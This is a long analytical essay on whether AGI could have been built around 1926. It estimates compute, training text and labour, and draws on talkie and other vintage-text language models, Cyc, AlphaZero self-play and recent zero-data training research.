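None of this applies to an AI that people write by hand, since a program that does not learn needs no training compute. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated how much work that would take. His goal was a machine that could play the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that about 10^9 binary digits of storage would be enough. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that about sixty people could finish in fifty years:

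60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

Turing's estimate comes to 3,000 person-years, at least thirty times the labor IBM put into Watson. It assumes that the programmers take no days off and already know what to write. It also assumes that they discard no work ("if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", as Turing put it), but every research project, including Watson, has discarded some.

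He also thought that the problem was mainly one of programming and that engineers would probably make whatever hardware advances it needed. His figure for storage looks low today, at least for programs that learn. At 16 binary digits each, talkie's parameters take up about 2 × 10^11 binary digits, which is 200 times his figure, and talkie is far from AGI.

The closest test of Turing's plan is probably Cyc, an American project begun in 1984 to write common sense into a computer by hand. By one widely quoted estimate it took about 2,000 person-years, and it did not produce anything close to general intelligence. Turing himself wanted a quicker method. He proposed building a simpler machine, like a child's mind, and teaching it, which is closer to what developers do now.

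### Too early or too late?

Sara Hooker calls what happened to neural networks the "hardware lottery". An idea wins the lottery when it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Charles Babbage lost it with the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer he designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he could not get precise enough parts, and others rediscovered many of its principles a century later.

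Hooker argues that neural networks lost for decades in the same way. Ordinary processors work through instructions largely one at a time, but a neural network needs many simple multiplications at once. Researchers pointed this out in the early 1980s, but most of the special AI machines companies built that decade, and the field's favourite programming languages, suited logic programs instead. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics chips made for video games were good at this kind of arithmetic. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

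Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, likewise dates many of the ideas behind modern AI to a single year, 1990–91, in his own laboratory in Munich. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and other researchers dispute some of his claims to have been first. But if he is even partly right, the ideas existed about twenty years before there were machines that could show their value.

Hooker's examples are ideas that came before the hardware was ready. The economist Alex Tabarrok collects ideas that could have come much earlier than they did, which he calls ideas behind their time. Kottke's *Ideas Behind Their Time* lists some from a column by Tim Harford, including the flying shuttle and the bicycle. The flying shuttle, invented in 1733, greatly sped up the ancient craft of weaving and needed no new materials or science. The bicycle did not exist even in a primitive form until the early 1800s.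 If neural networks are like the flying shuttle, people might have invented them much sooner.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. The writer Brian Potter used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate when each of a long list of inventions first became possible. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes his finding that for most of them, the gap between that date and the actual invention "is not particularly large". Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) likewise reports that most could not have come earlier. Claude's estimates deserve some caution, but they would have to be wrong in the same direction across much of the list to reverse the pattern.

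The Roots of Progress essay *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* also says that an invention must have a market and be technically possible. A digit reader that needed 64,000 clerks would have had no market.

The electronic computer might have been built earlier. The Roots of Progress suggests that after 1907 engineers may have lacked only "a key insight", because vacuum tubes already existed and could be fairly reliable if left switched on. But even if someone had built ENIAC in 1907 and hardware had then improved as fast as it did after 1945, a machine as fast as Roadrunner, which could have trained talkie in under a year, would not have arrived until about 1970.

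Steven Byrnes thinks that a much more efficient way to build AI has yet to be found, and that it could produce AGI on something like a single gaming chip. In *Foom & Doom 1* he concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he points to exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Even a single gaming chip is more than ten billion times as fast as Richardson's hall.

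### A 2026 textbook in 1926

The blog Isegoria uses "time-traveler technologies" for ideas that a visitor from the future could put into practice without first building dozens of other technologies. Its example, from the novel *Lest Darkness Fall*, is a time traveler who introduces Arabic numerals and double-entry bookkeeping to Rome under the Ostrogoths. A perceptron might qualify, but a language model does not because it depends on too many other technologies.

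Still, a 1926 team with a 2026 AI textbook would know that the method works, which it could not have learned through cleverness alone. Small experiments would have suggested otherwise. The team could skip the decades that researchers spent writing rules by hand, and it would have backpropagation, the transformer and the right ratio of text to parameters from the first day.

Using the book would be harder. Training depends on many settings that researchers find by trial and error, and the right settings change with the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with an older method of adjusting parameters when they processed more than 128 examples at a time. They had modern chips and could try something else, but in the hall, one failed attempt at even the digit reader would waste months. The team would also have to ignore much of the book's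 advice, because the newest designs would do no better than older ones at that scale.

If they believed the book, they would probably stop trying to train anything large once they read how much compute it takes. The sensible plan would be to work on transistors, but an AI textbook explains how to use chips, not how to purify silicon. They would also need much more text to train the eventual model. An 800-page textbook contains about 320,000 tokens, and talkie was trained on 260 billion.

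## Was there enough written knowledge before the internet?

Even with the necessary computers, a team in 1926 would have needed text to train on. Libraries were full of print, but none of it was machine-readable. Whether the team could have assembled enough training text depends on how much people had written and how hard it would have been to convert.

### What the internet supplied

Machine-readable text was scarce for decades, even among people who had computers. In 1949 the Jesuit priest Roberto Busa began an index to the works of Thomas Aquinas with IBM's help. His operators punched about 11 million words onto cards, and the project took around thirty years, though much of that time went into analysing the words. In the early 1960s, researchers at Brown University prepared a million words of American English for computers, and linguists used the collection for decades. Robert Mercer,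 who worked on speech recognition at IBM in the 1970s, later recalled that even a million words in computer-readable form were hard to find.

The web solved this problem by accident, because people typed things for their own reasons and put them where a program could copy them. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, runs a program that collects pages by following links from one to the next. It gives the collected pages away, typically more than two billion at a time. OpenAI took most of the training text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, from Common Crawl. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, some of which earlier models had written. That is nearly 140 times as much text as talkie had.

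So much raw text would have been of little use if people had needed to label it first. *how did large language models get that way*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that training on labelled examples can work very well but is "painfully expensive", because somebody has to check or write every example. A language model needs no labels because it learns by predicting the next word, which the text already contains. This changed researchers' habits. The pseudonymous writer roon wrote in 2022 that they had once been "obsessed with cleaning their datasets" but now tended to feed their models enormous, barely filtered copies of the internet.

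The internet also made labelling cheaper where AI did need it. In 2007, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began ImageNet, a collection that grew to more than 14 million labelled pictures. They took their categories from WordNet, the database of words that Watson also used, and found candidate pictures with search engines. Li first considered paying students to check the pictures, but calculated that it would take them 90 years. Her team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and about 49,000 workers in 167 countries did the checking. In 2012, a neural network trained on 1.2 million of the pictures made far fewer mistakes than its rivals in the yearly ImageNet competition, which persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously.

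A government in 1926 could have hired 49,000 clerks. It would have had more trouble finding 14 million varied photographs.

### Did the internet matter more than the transformer?

Kevin Lu, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2025 essay called *The Only Important Technology Is the Internet* that the main obstacle in AI is data, and that the internet is what allowed language models to keep improving with size. He thinks researchers spend too much effort on model designs such as the transformer and should study where good data comes from.

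*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) gives a reason he might be right. Language models improve quite predictably as they grow, and the essay traces this to the data. Natural data contains a few very common patterns and many rarer ones, so bigger models keep finding more to learn, with a smaller benefit each time. A good network is just a general tool for finding these patterns.

But the same essay says that the effects of the data, the design and the training process multiply, and that the patterns in the data show up fully only when the other two are good enough. If so, asking which mattered most is a bit like asking whether a field's length or width contributes more to its area. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that the transformer cuts the compute needed at large scale by a factor of 352 also counts against Lu's argument. With an older design and the same compute, models would have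 learned much less from the same web pages.

Another objection is that most of the internet is not needed. In an online discussion of the 2023 Microsoft paper *Textbooks Are All You Need*, one commenter argues that almost all training data is useless. According to the commenter, copying the whole internet worked because researchers were too bad at choosing the right data, and using everything at least kept them from leaving out the good parts. The commenter thinks the best amount of data for training an AGI would be many orders of magnitude smaller than what the first one will use.

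Someone who spends three hours a day reading at 250 words a minute reads about 330 million words in twenty years, or 440 million tokens. Talkie's training text was about 600 times longer. People also learn from seeing, talking and doing things, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that the text available in 1926 was more than enough for some kind of learner.

"Textbooks Are All You Need", a Microsoft paper, is weaker evidence for training on books alone than its title suggests. It describes a small model, phi-1, that solved roughly half of a standard set of programming problems at the first attempt, a good result for a model trained on only about seven billion tokens. But GPT-3.5 wrote the textbooks and GPT-4 helped select the rest of the training text, so phi-1 depended on models that had been trained on text from the internet. A team in 1926 would have had to choose the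 right books without knowing what kind of text a language model learns from.

### What talkie learned from old books

Talkie comes closest to testing Lu's claim, because its developers kept the transformer but trained it without web text. Levine and colleagues collected hundreds of billions of tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They trained the model on 260 billion tokens, or 20 for each of its 13 billion parameters, which is about the ratio that DeepMind recommended after Chinchilla.

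They also built a "modern twin" with the same design and trained it with the same amount of compute on web pages from FineWeb, a cleaned-up selection from Common Crawl. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the kind of text, not the amount.

On average, talkie did worse than its twin. It came close on tests of core language understanding and of working with numbers, and fell behind mainly on tests of knowledge. Many of the questions were about things that did not exist in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the knowledge gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from badly scanned text and from differences in what the old and new texts are about.

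This is evidence both for and against Lu's claim. A transformer seems able to learn language and arithmetic from old books and newspapers instead of web text, at least up to this size. But talkie's developers could get those books and newspapers only because others had scanned them and put them online.

A harder test was whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program one. The researchers compared pairs of models, one trained on old text and the other on web text. They showed each model a few Python functions as examples, then gave it a new problem from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly with size.

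Levine and colleagues had their best success with a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. They take this as a hint that the model understands what it means to undo an operation. It might be, but a one-character change in 100 attempts is weak evidence.

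They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Levine said in April 2026 that he would do his best to share the text, or at least the programs to reproduce the collection, but at the end of May talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still listed no datasets.

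The project also planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In mid-September its website still described the model as forthcoming, and there is no sign of its release. The claim that old text is enough to train a model at the level of GPT-3.5 is therefore still a forecast.

### How far to trust talkie as evidence

Talkie's scores probably understate how much a model could learn from the old texts, because talkie was trained on poor copies. Optical character recognition software converted scanned pages into its training text, and this software works poorly on old type and stained paper. Talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, has "Emerald Cit4" instead of "Emerald City".

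Levine and colleagues measured the damage from transcription errors by training models on machine and human transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of compute, models trained on the machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of those trained on the human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text, which would invalidate the experiment.

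Some modern facts leaked into talkie's training data. An earlier, smaller version could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name New Deal laws. The full version can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes how such leaks happen, such as when an old book has a modern preface or footnotes, or a library catalogue gives the wrong date. A few leaked pages are unlikely to explain talkie's results in arithmetic or general language, but they would matter a lot if talkie seemed to predict an invention.

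It shows little sign of doing that. When somebody asked it about the world of 2026, it predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days, though the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. This may be because much of its training text was decades old by 1930, and it wasn't trained to prefer the latest information.

The chat version of talkie also depends on modern AI. Its developers began by turning regularly structured books, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing, into questions and answers. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the model's replies, which raised its average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The process left the smaller version answering in lists, like a modern website.

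For the question of whether AGI could have been built a century earlier, Claude's help matters less than it might seem. It affected the chat version but not the base model, and people in 1926 could have scored the replies themselves.

The more serious limitation is that the rest of the project relied on the technology of 2026, including the chips, the transformer and the programs that sorted the text, so Talkie is evidence only about the text. Even with the same text, Richardson's hall would have needed 100 billion years to do the arithmetic.

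### Other models trained on old text

In independent tests, talkie scored higher than other vintage models but well below a good modern one. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913 and compared it with several other models, including GPT-1900, from the developer of the Machina Mirabilis project. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests where guessing gets about 25.

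| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Everyday situations | Easier school science | Harder school science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 25.9 | 30.3 | 22.0 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 28.2 | 33.9 | 22.9 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 32.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 36.1 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
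| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 48.8 | 50.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 65.9 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Talkie does only slightly better than GPT-2 XL on two of the three tests, although GPT-2 XL is seven years older and an eighth of the size. At first glance, old text seems much worse for training than web text.

But part of the difference is that the tests are in modern English. In HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations, a model reads a description of a scene and predicts what is likely to happen next. Luo and colleagues kept only the scenes that would have made sense before 1800, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in old-fashioned prose. Baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent, while talkie's rose from 51.2 to 52.3, so Qwen3-4B's lead shrank from 15 points to less than two.

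The rewritten test presumably handicaps the modern model, much as the original handicaps the old one, so the real difference in common sense is probably somewhere between the two results. Even so, talkie comes surprisingly close to Qwen3-4B, which was trained on nearly 140 times as much text. This may be partly because Qwen3-4B has less than a third of talkie's parameters.

The older models did poorly on questions about history. Luo and colleagues asked each one about events from before its cutoff and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some further detail. Talkie's chat version answered correctly for 34.5 percent of the events, but its base model did so for only 2.9 percent. TypewriterLM reached 6.2 percent at best, and TimeCapsuleLLM got none right. Talkie's base model had most likely absorbed the facts but was bad at answering questions, although the chat version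 may also have learned some facts from Claude.

The same questions give a rough measure of leakage. For events after the end of 1930, talkie never gave both the right year and correct details, and it gave correct details without the year less than 1 percent of the time. TypewriterLM produced information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a publication the library had catalogued under its first year, which was before 1913, although it continued for decades.

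Ranke-4B, built by economic historians at Zurich and Cologne, is a family of four-billion-parameter models with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that each was trained on 80 billion tokens. Ranke-4B's developers say they chose these from about 600 billion tokens of dated text, which makes Levine and colleagues' figure of over a trillion easier to believe. Luo and colleagues did not include Ranke-4B in their comparison.

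Making a vintage model has become cheap. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes one with 340 million parameters and a training-data cutoff of 1900 that cost about $80 to build. Constantin worked mostly alone and used a home computer for everything except the final training run. Preparing the text took him the longest.

Much less text is available outside English. *Wieszcz-XIX* presents a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, less than 2 percent of the amount used to train talkie. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for Classical Chinese. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, a Polish article on how to keep anachronisms out of such models, says that there is still not enough ready-to-use historical text for very large ones. This is consistent with the estimate of a trillion tokens, because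 the pages may well exist, but in 2026 people still had to find, scan, transcribe and date them.

### Could such a model discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test for a vintage model, which is to train it on text up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Luo and colleagues call this the "AGI Einstein test".

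Most of the pieces of general relativity were in print by 1911. Einstein had published his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had described the necessary mathematics in 1900. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. So a lack of published material is not the obvious obstacle, and Einstein did put the theory together, with help from a mathematician friend.

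Levine and colleagues raise Hassabis's question but report no attempt to test it, and today's vintage models are far too weak to pass. TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is two years later than the test allows, gets 27.9 percent on the harder school science questions, barely better than guessing. GPT-1900 does slightly worse than guessing. If models like these fail to find general relativity, we learn almost nothing about whether the texts of 1911 were sufficient, because a web-trained model of the same quality would fail too.

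A success would be hard to trust for a different reason. A single paragraph from a later physics textbook could reveal the answer, and TypewriterLM shows how easily a misdated publication can slip through. The test also requires more than AGI as defined here, since most professional physicists of 1911 did not discover general relativity.

### Typing out the library

Suppose that a government in 1926 wanted talkie's 260 billion tokens in machine-readable form and had no scanners. That is about 195 billion words. A typist who manages 40 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year copies 4.8 million words a year, so the job takes

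195 billion ÷ 4.8 million ≈ 40,000 typist-years

or 4,000 typists for ten years. The American census of 1920 counted roughly 600,000 stenographers and typists, who between them could have finished in less than a month. At $1,200 a year each, a plausible office wage for the time, the typing would have cost around $50 million. The Panama Canal had cost the United States about $375 million.

The equipment to put text on tape existed too. Telegraph companies already used keyboards that punched letters as patterns of holes in paper tape. At ten characters to the inch, the whole collection would fill about three million kilometres of tape, nearly eight times the distance to the Moon. At ten characters a second, 3,700 tape readers would take a year to read it once. That would have been absurd but possible, whereas no amount of money could have bought the necessary arithmetic.

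A typed library might even have produced a better talkie than the real one. People make mistakes when they type, but Levine and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model learns much more from human transcriptions than from the scans they used.

A handful of great libraries would probably have held enough text. Harvard's library has released a collection of 242 billion tokens from its own scanned books, and Luo and colleagues used it for nearly all of TypewriterLM's training. The collection covers many languages and includes some later books, and they kept only about 53 billion tokens after filtering.

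### How far a trillion tokens would go

Copying gets harder at the scale of today's models, and eventually there is no text left to copy. Copying a trillion tokens would take about 156,000 typist-years, which is still conceivable. Copying the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would take 5.6 million typist-years, or more than nine years of work by every typist in the United States. People may not have written that much in English by 1926, and certainly no one has found that much English text from the period as of 2026.

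There are ways to make the text go further. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can read the same text up to four times and learn almost as much as it would from new text. Luo and colleagues went through theirs about 2.6 times. If a trillion tokens can do the work of four trillion, the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter allows a model of 200 billion parameters:

6 × 200 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

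That is about a quarter of the common estimates for GPT-4. With the methods of the early 2020s, the English text of 1930 would be enough to train a model somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither of which is an AGI. Text in other languages would add to the supply, as would anything the builders wrote specially for the machine.

The old libraries contain no computer programs and nothing about how to build a neural network. This may be a bigger problem than their size, because an AGI has to be able to do AI research. The builders could write a programming manual and add it to the collection, but talkie's results suggest that a few examples are not enough for a model of its size. Modern models learned to program from an enormous number of examples that people had shared online.

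### Entering knowledge by hand

Cyc, a common-sense project that began in 1984, started with knowledge entered by hand rather than learned from text. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, planned for ten years of work. His staff used a logical language that a computer could reason with to write statements that encyclopedias leave out, such as that a dead person no longer buys things. Lenat thought a program would need a large stock of these statements before it could understand what it read, and he expected that Cyc would then learn mostly by reading for itself.

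Cyc never reached its goal, and the project was still running when Lenat died in 2023. According to a 2025 history by Yuxi Liu, its 2,000 person-years of work produced about 30 million statements and cost $200 million. Cyc did find some commercial and government users.

Those figures come to 15,000 statements per person per year, or one every eight minutes of working time. If each statement is worth ten words of ordinary English, each Cyc employee entered the equivalent of 150,000 words a year, while a typist copies 4.8 million. At that pace, Cyc's staff would have needed 1.3 million person-years to enter as much material as talkie was trained on. Word counts are a crude comparison, because Cyc statements are precise and most newspaper text isn't. But a typist needs no training in logic and doesn't have to understand the text.

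Lenat's reason for working by hand looks weaker now than it did in 1984. Talkie picks the right continuation out of four for about half of the everyday scenes in HellaSwag, although nobody gave it any rules about how the world works. Evidently people write down more common sense than Lenat supposed, if only in passing. Lenat still saw a use for Cyc in 2023, when he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models are unreliable partly because they do not reason in explicit steps, and that a system like Cyc could check their answers.

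## Can an AI learn without being given human knowledge?

A team without a digitised library might try a blank start, in which the AI learns everything from its own experience. This has worked for board games since 2017.

### Learning Go from the rules alone

DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go, an old Asian board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016 had started by copying the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described its training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017):

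1. A neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its parameters start out random, so both are worthless at first.
2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, concentrating on the moves that look best so far. This takes about 0.4 seconds, and the move it explores most is usually better than the network's first guess.
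3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the results of the search, and its forecasts closer to the actual result.
5. If the new network wins more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over and guides the search in later games.

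The loop can start from random play because even a badly played game has a definite winner. The network can learn to recognise lost positions near the end of a game, which helps the search evaluate positions a few moves earlier, and so on back towards the opening.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about 27 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. It later beat that version by 100 games to 0.

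AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go knowledge, in a somewhat different order. After three hours of training it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory. It found corner sequences that professionals use and came to prefer some that were previously unknown. But it was slow to learn ladders, the long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners.

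Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to copy expert moves. This network played better at first and stayed better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught player could beat it within a day of training.

Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced a more general version, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go:

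| Game | Time to overtake a champion program | Full training | Games against itself | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after its three days |

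Critics complained that Stockfish had played with too little memory and an unusual time limit. DeepMind held a longer match under fairer conditions in 2018, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

The training times are short because 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated the games in parallel. Each chip could do at most about 92 trillion operations a second, so generating chess games for nine hours took at most about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. Training talkie to continue English text, using 260 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10^22, so learning chess from scratch may have taken nearly as much computation.

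### What the builders still supplied

DeepMind gave both programs perfect knowledge of the rules, including which moves were legal, when a game was over and who had won. The researchers also chose a type of network that suits a square grid, borrowed its design from image recognition, and tuned the search. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating the board doesn't change how good a Go position is for either player. All of this is human knowledge, even though none of it is advice on how to play well.

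The rules of a game matter more than their short length suggests. Because they are exact, the program can work out what a move leads to without testing it on a person. They also settle who won, so losses reveal bad strategies, and playing another million games requires only chips and electricity. To learn medicine this way, an AI would need an exact simulation of the human body and a reliable way to tell whether each treatment had worked.

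AlphaZero's knowledge was also specific to each game. Although the method is general, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Practising on computer programs

Computer code has some of the advantages of a board game, because running a program shows what it does. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this to let a language model set its own exercises. Each exercise involves a short program, an input and an output. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. The system then checks the answer by running the code in Python.

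The model earns a reward for solving exercises and another for setting good ones:

reward for setting an exercise = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

The reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. An exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, so the reward favors exercises that are hard but possible. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

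They tested the resulting models on problems that people had written. Their main model, with seven billion parameters, improved from an average of 40.2 to 50.4 across programming and mathematics. The best rival that had practised on human-made problems scored 48.6. In mathematics alone, the model improved from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Three rivals that had practised on human-made mathematics problems did better, scoring up to 45.8.

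Despite the name "Absolute Zero", the model had already learned from trillions of tokens of human text and code before it set its first exercise. The gain also depended on the starting model. Three versions of the same coding model, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family gained only 3.2. Most of the gain probably came from sharpening abilities that the models had already picked up from people.

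Other recent work has the same limitation. *SPADE* (2026) describes methods in which language models produce their own training data with varying amounts of outside help. In one of them, a model is given only a topic, writes questions about it, and treats the majority of its own answers as correct. This works without a machine to mark the answers, but a model that is usually wrong about something will learn to be wrong more consistently.

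### Starting from random numbers

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI much less to start with. It uses two models, both with random parameters. The first, the generator, writes programs in a tiny language with eight basic instructions. A simulated computer runs the programs, which produce strings of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, pictures and sound. The second model, the learner, is trained to predict the next byte, much as a language model predicts the next token.

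The generator needs a way to tell which programs are worth learning from. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it for strings that were hard to predict, but random noise is hard to predict and contains nothing to learn. They settled on rewarding programs that would move the learner's parameters in the same direction as recent training. This favors patterns the learner has half mastered over noise, which doesn't move the parameters in a consistent direction.

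They then tested the learner on English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its errors fell steadily as the two models trained more, following the same kind of curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to ordinary language models. Progress was much slower when the researchers drew programs at random instead of using the generator.

Cowsik and colleagues say that the errors fell at a rate comparable to that of training on real data, but that does not mean they were as low. The start was also not entirely blank, because the researchers used some web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though never to adjust the parameters, and they picked the generator's reward after trying several.

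A more basic limit is that the learner can only pick up general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, which Cowsik and colleagues distinguish from the particular facts in any one collection of data. No amount of practice on made-up programs could teach it that Paris is the capital of France. An AI with no information about the outside world might rediscover a good deal of mathematics, but it could not learn geography.

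### Byrnes's case for a better learner

Steven Byrnes thinks an AI could learn about the whole world in roughly the way AlphaZero learned chess. His main evidence, in *Foom & Doom 1*, is that humans invented farming, science and computers with nobody outside humanity to teach them. They did this with one basic brain design, which evolved on the African savannah, where life had little to do with any of these inventions. Some learning method can therefore get from nothing to modern technology, and he expects researchers to find one like it.

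Byrnes thinks it would need about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 finished training that year, and a thousandth of its estimated compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the same as talkie's. A single gaming chip, at roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, could do that in about six years. He expects developers to spread the work over many chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

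He also thinks that once the new method can do anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Even 30 person-years is less than IBM put into Watson. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI progress, estimates millions of person-years for the same step.

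Byrnes's figure leaves out the work of finding the method and making it do anything impressive, which he thinks is most of the job. He says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain's method and still have dozens of conflicting theories about it.

He expects the last part to be quick because of how AlphaZero learned. It had to work up to the level of a skilled human, and then its developers had to do very little more for it to go far beyond that. Language models reach a human level sooner by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation stops improving them at about the level of existing human knowledge. If he is right about the new method, progress could be sudden even before AI does any AI research.

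The analogy has an obvious gap because AlphaZero had a perfect referee. Byrnes addresses this in an earlier essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, under the name "autonomous learning". If a group of mathematicians were locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data. To do this, they have to come up with ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those.

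AlphaZero can easily pick out good ideas because checkmate is unambiguous. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof with near-perfect reliability once somebody has written it in a formal language. But people built modern mathematics without proof assistants, and there is nothing like Lean for law, business or military strategy. Byrnes says people manage without such tools by using discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else, which improves with practice.

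In that essay he grants that language models may have discernment, but he thinks they lack a good way to make its results last. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it permanently, and the next edition of a textbook can leave it out. A language model may detect the same mistake partway through a task, but its parameters don't change, so it can repeat the mistake in the next task. Later, in *Foom & Doom 1*, he wrote more confidently that language models would never reach superintelligence.

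Developers can make the results last, though, by training the model on its own successes. Absolute Zero does this after every batch of exercises. It is still unclear how much this helps in subjects where nothing can mark the answers. A gain of 15 points in mathematics from practising on code is encouraging, but the two subjects are closely related, and a machine could have marked the mathematics too. Byrnes mentions hearing that models trained to reason in this way got better at science problems and slightly worse at poetry.

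### How much work did humanity do?

People invented science without a teacher, but it took a very long time. Our species is around 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research group, estimates that about nine billion people had been born by 8000 BC. If they lived 20 years on average, that is 180 billion years of human life before farming had spread far.

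Tomasik uses this slowness to argue against a fast takeoff. Human genes have not changed much in the last 10,000 years, but culture has, and he calls it "the new genome" because it also builds up slowly by trial and error. On this view, the brain is only part of what makes people capable, and most of the rest is specialised knowledge they inherit from others. He therefore doubts that a random isolated person, or a random AGI, could work out general relativity.

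The general relativity example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random person with an excellent education couldn't have developed the theory either. A fairer test would be whether Einstein could have developed it if he had been raised alone. He almost certainly couldn't have, since even isolated communities have never come close.

But Byrnes imagines a million copies of something like the mathematician John von Neumann, rather than one random person. The copies can share what they learn directly, and they think so fast that each gets months or years of thinking time per day. If each gets one year per day, together they would do 365 million years of thinking in a calendar year. They would then need about 500 years to match the 180 billion years that people lived before farming.

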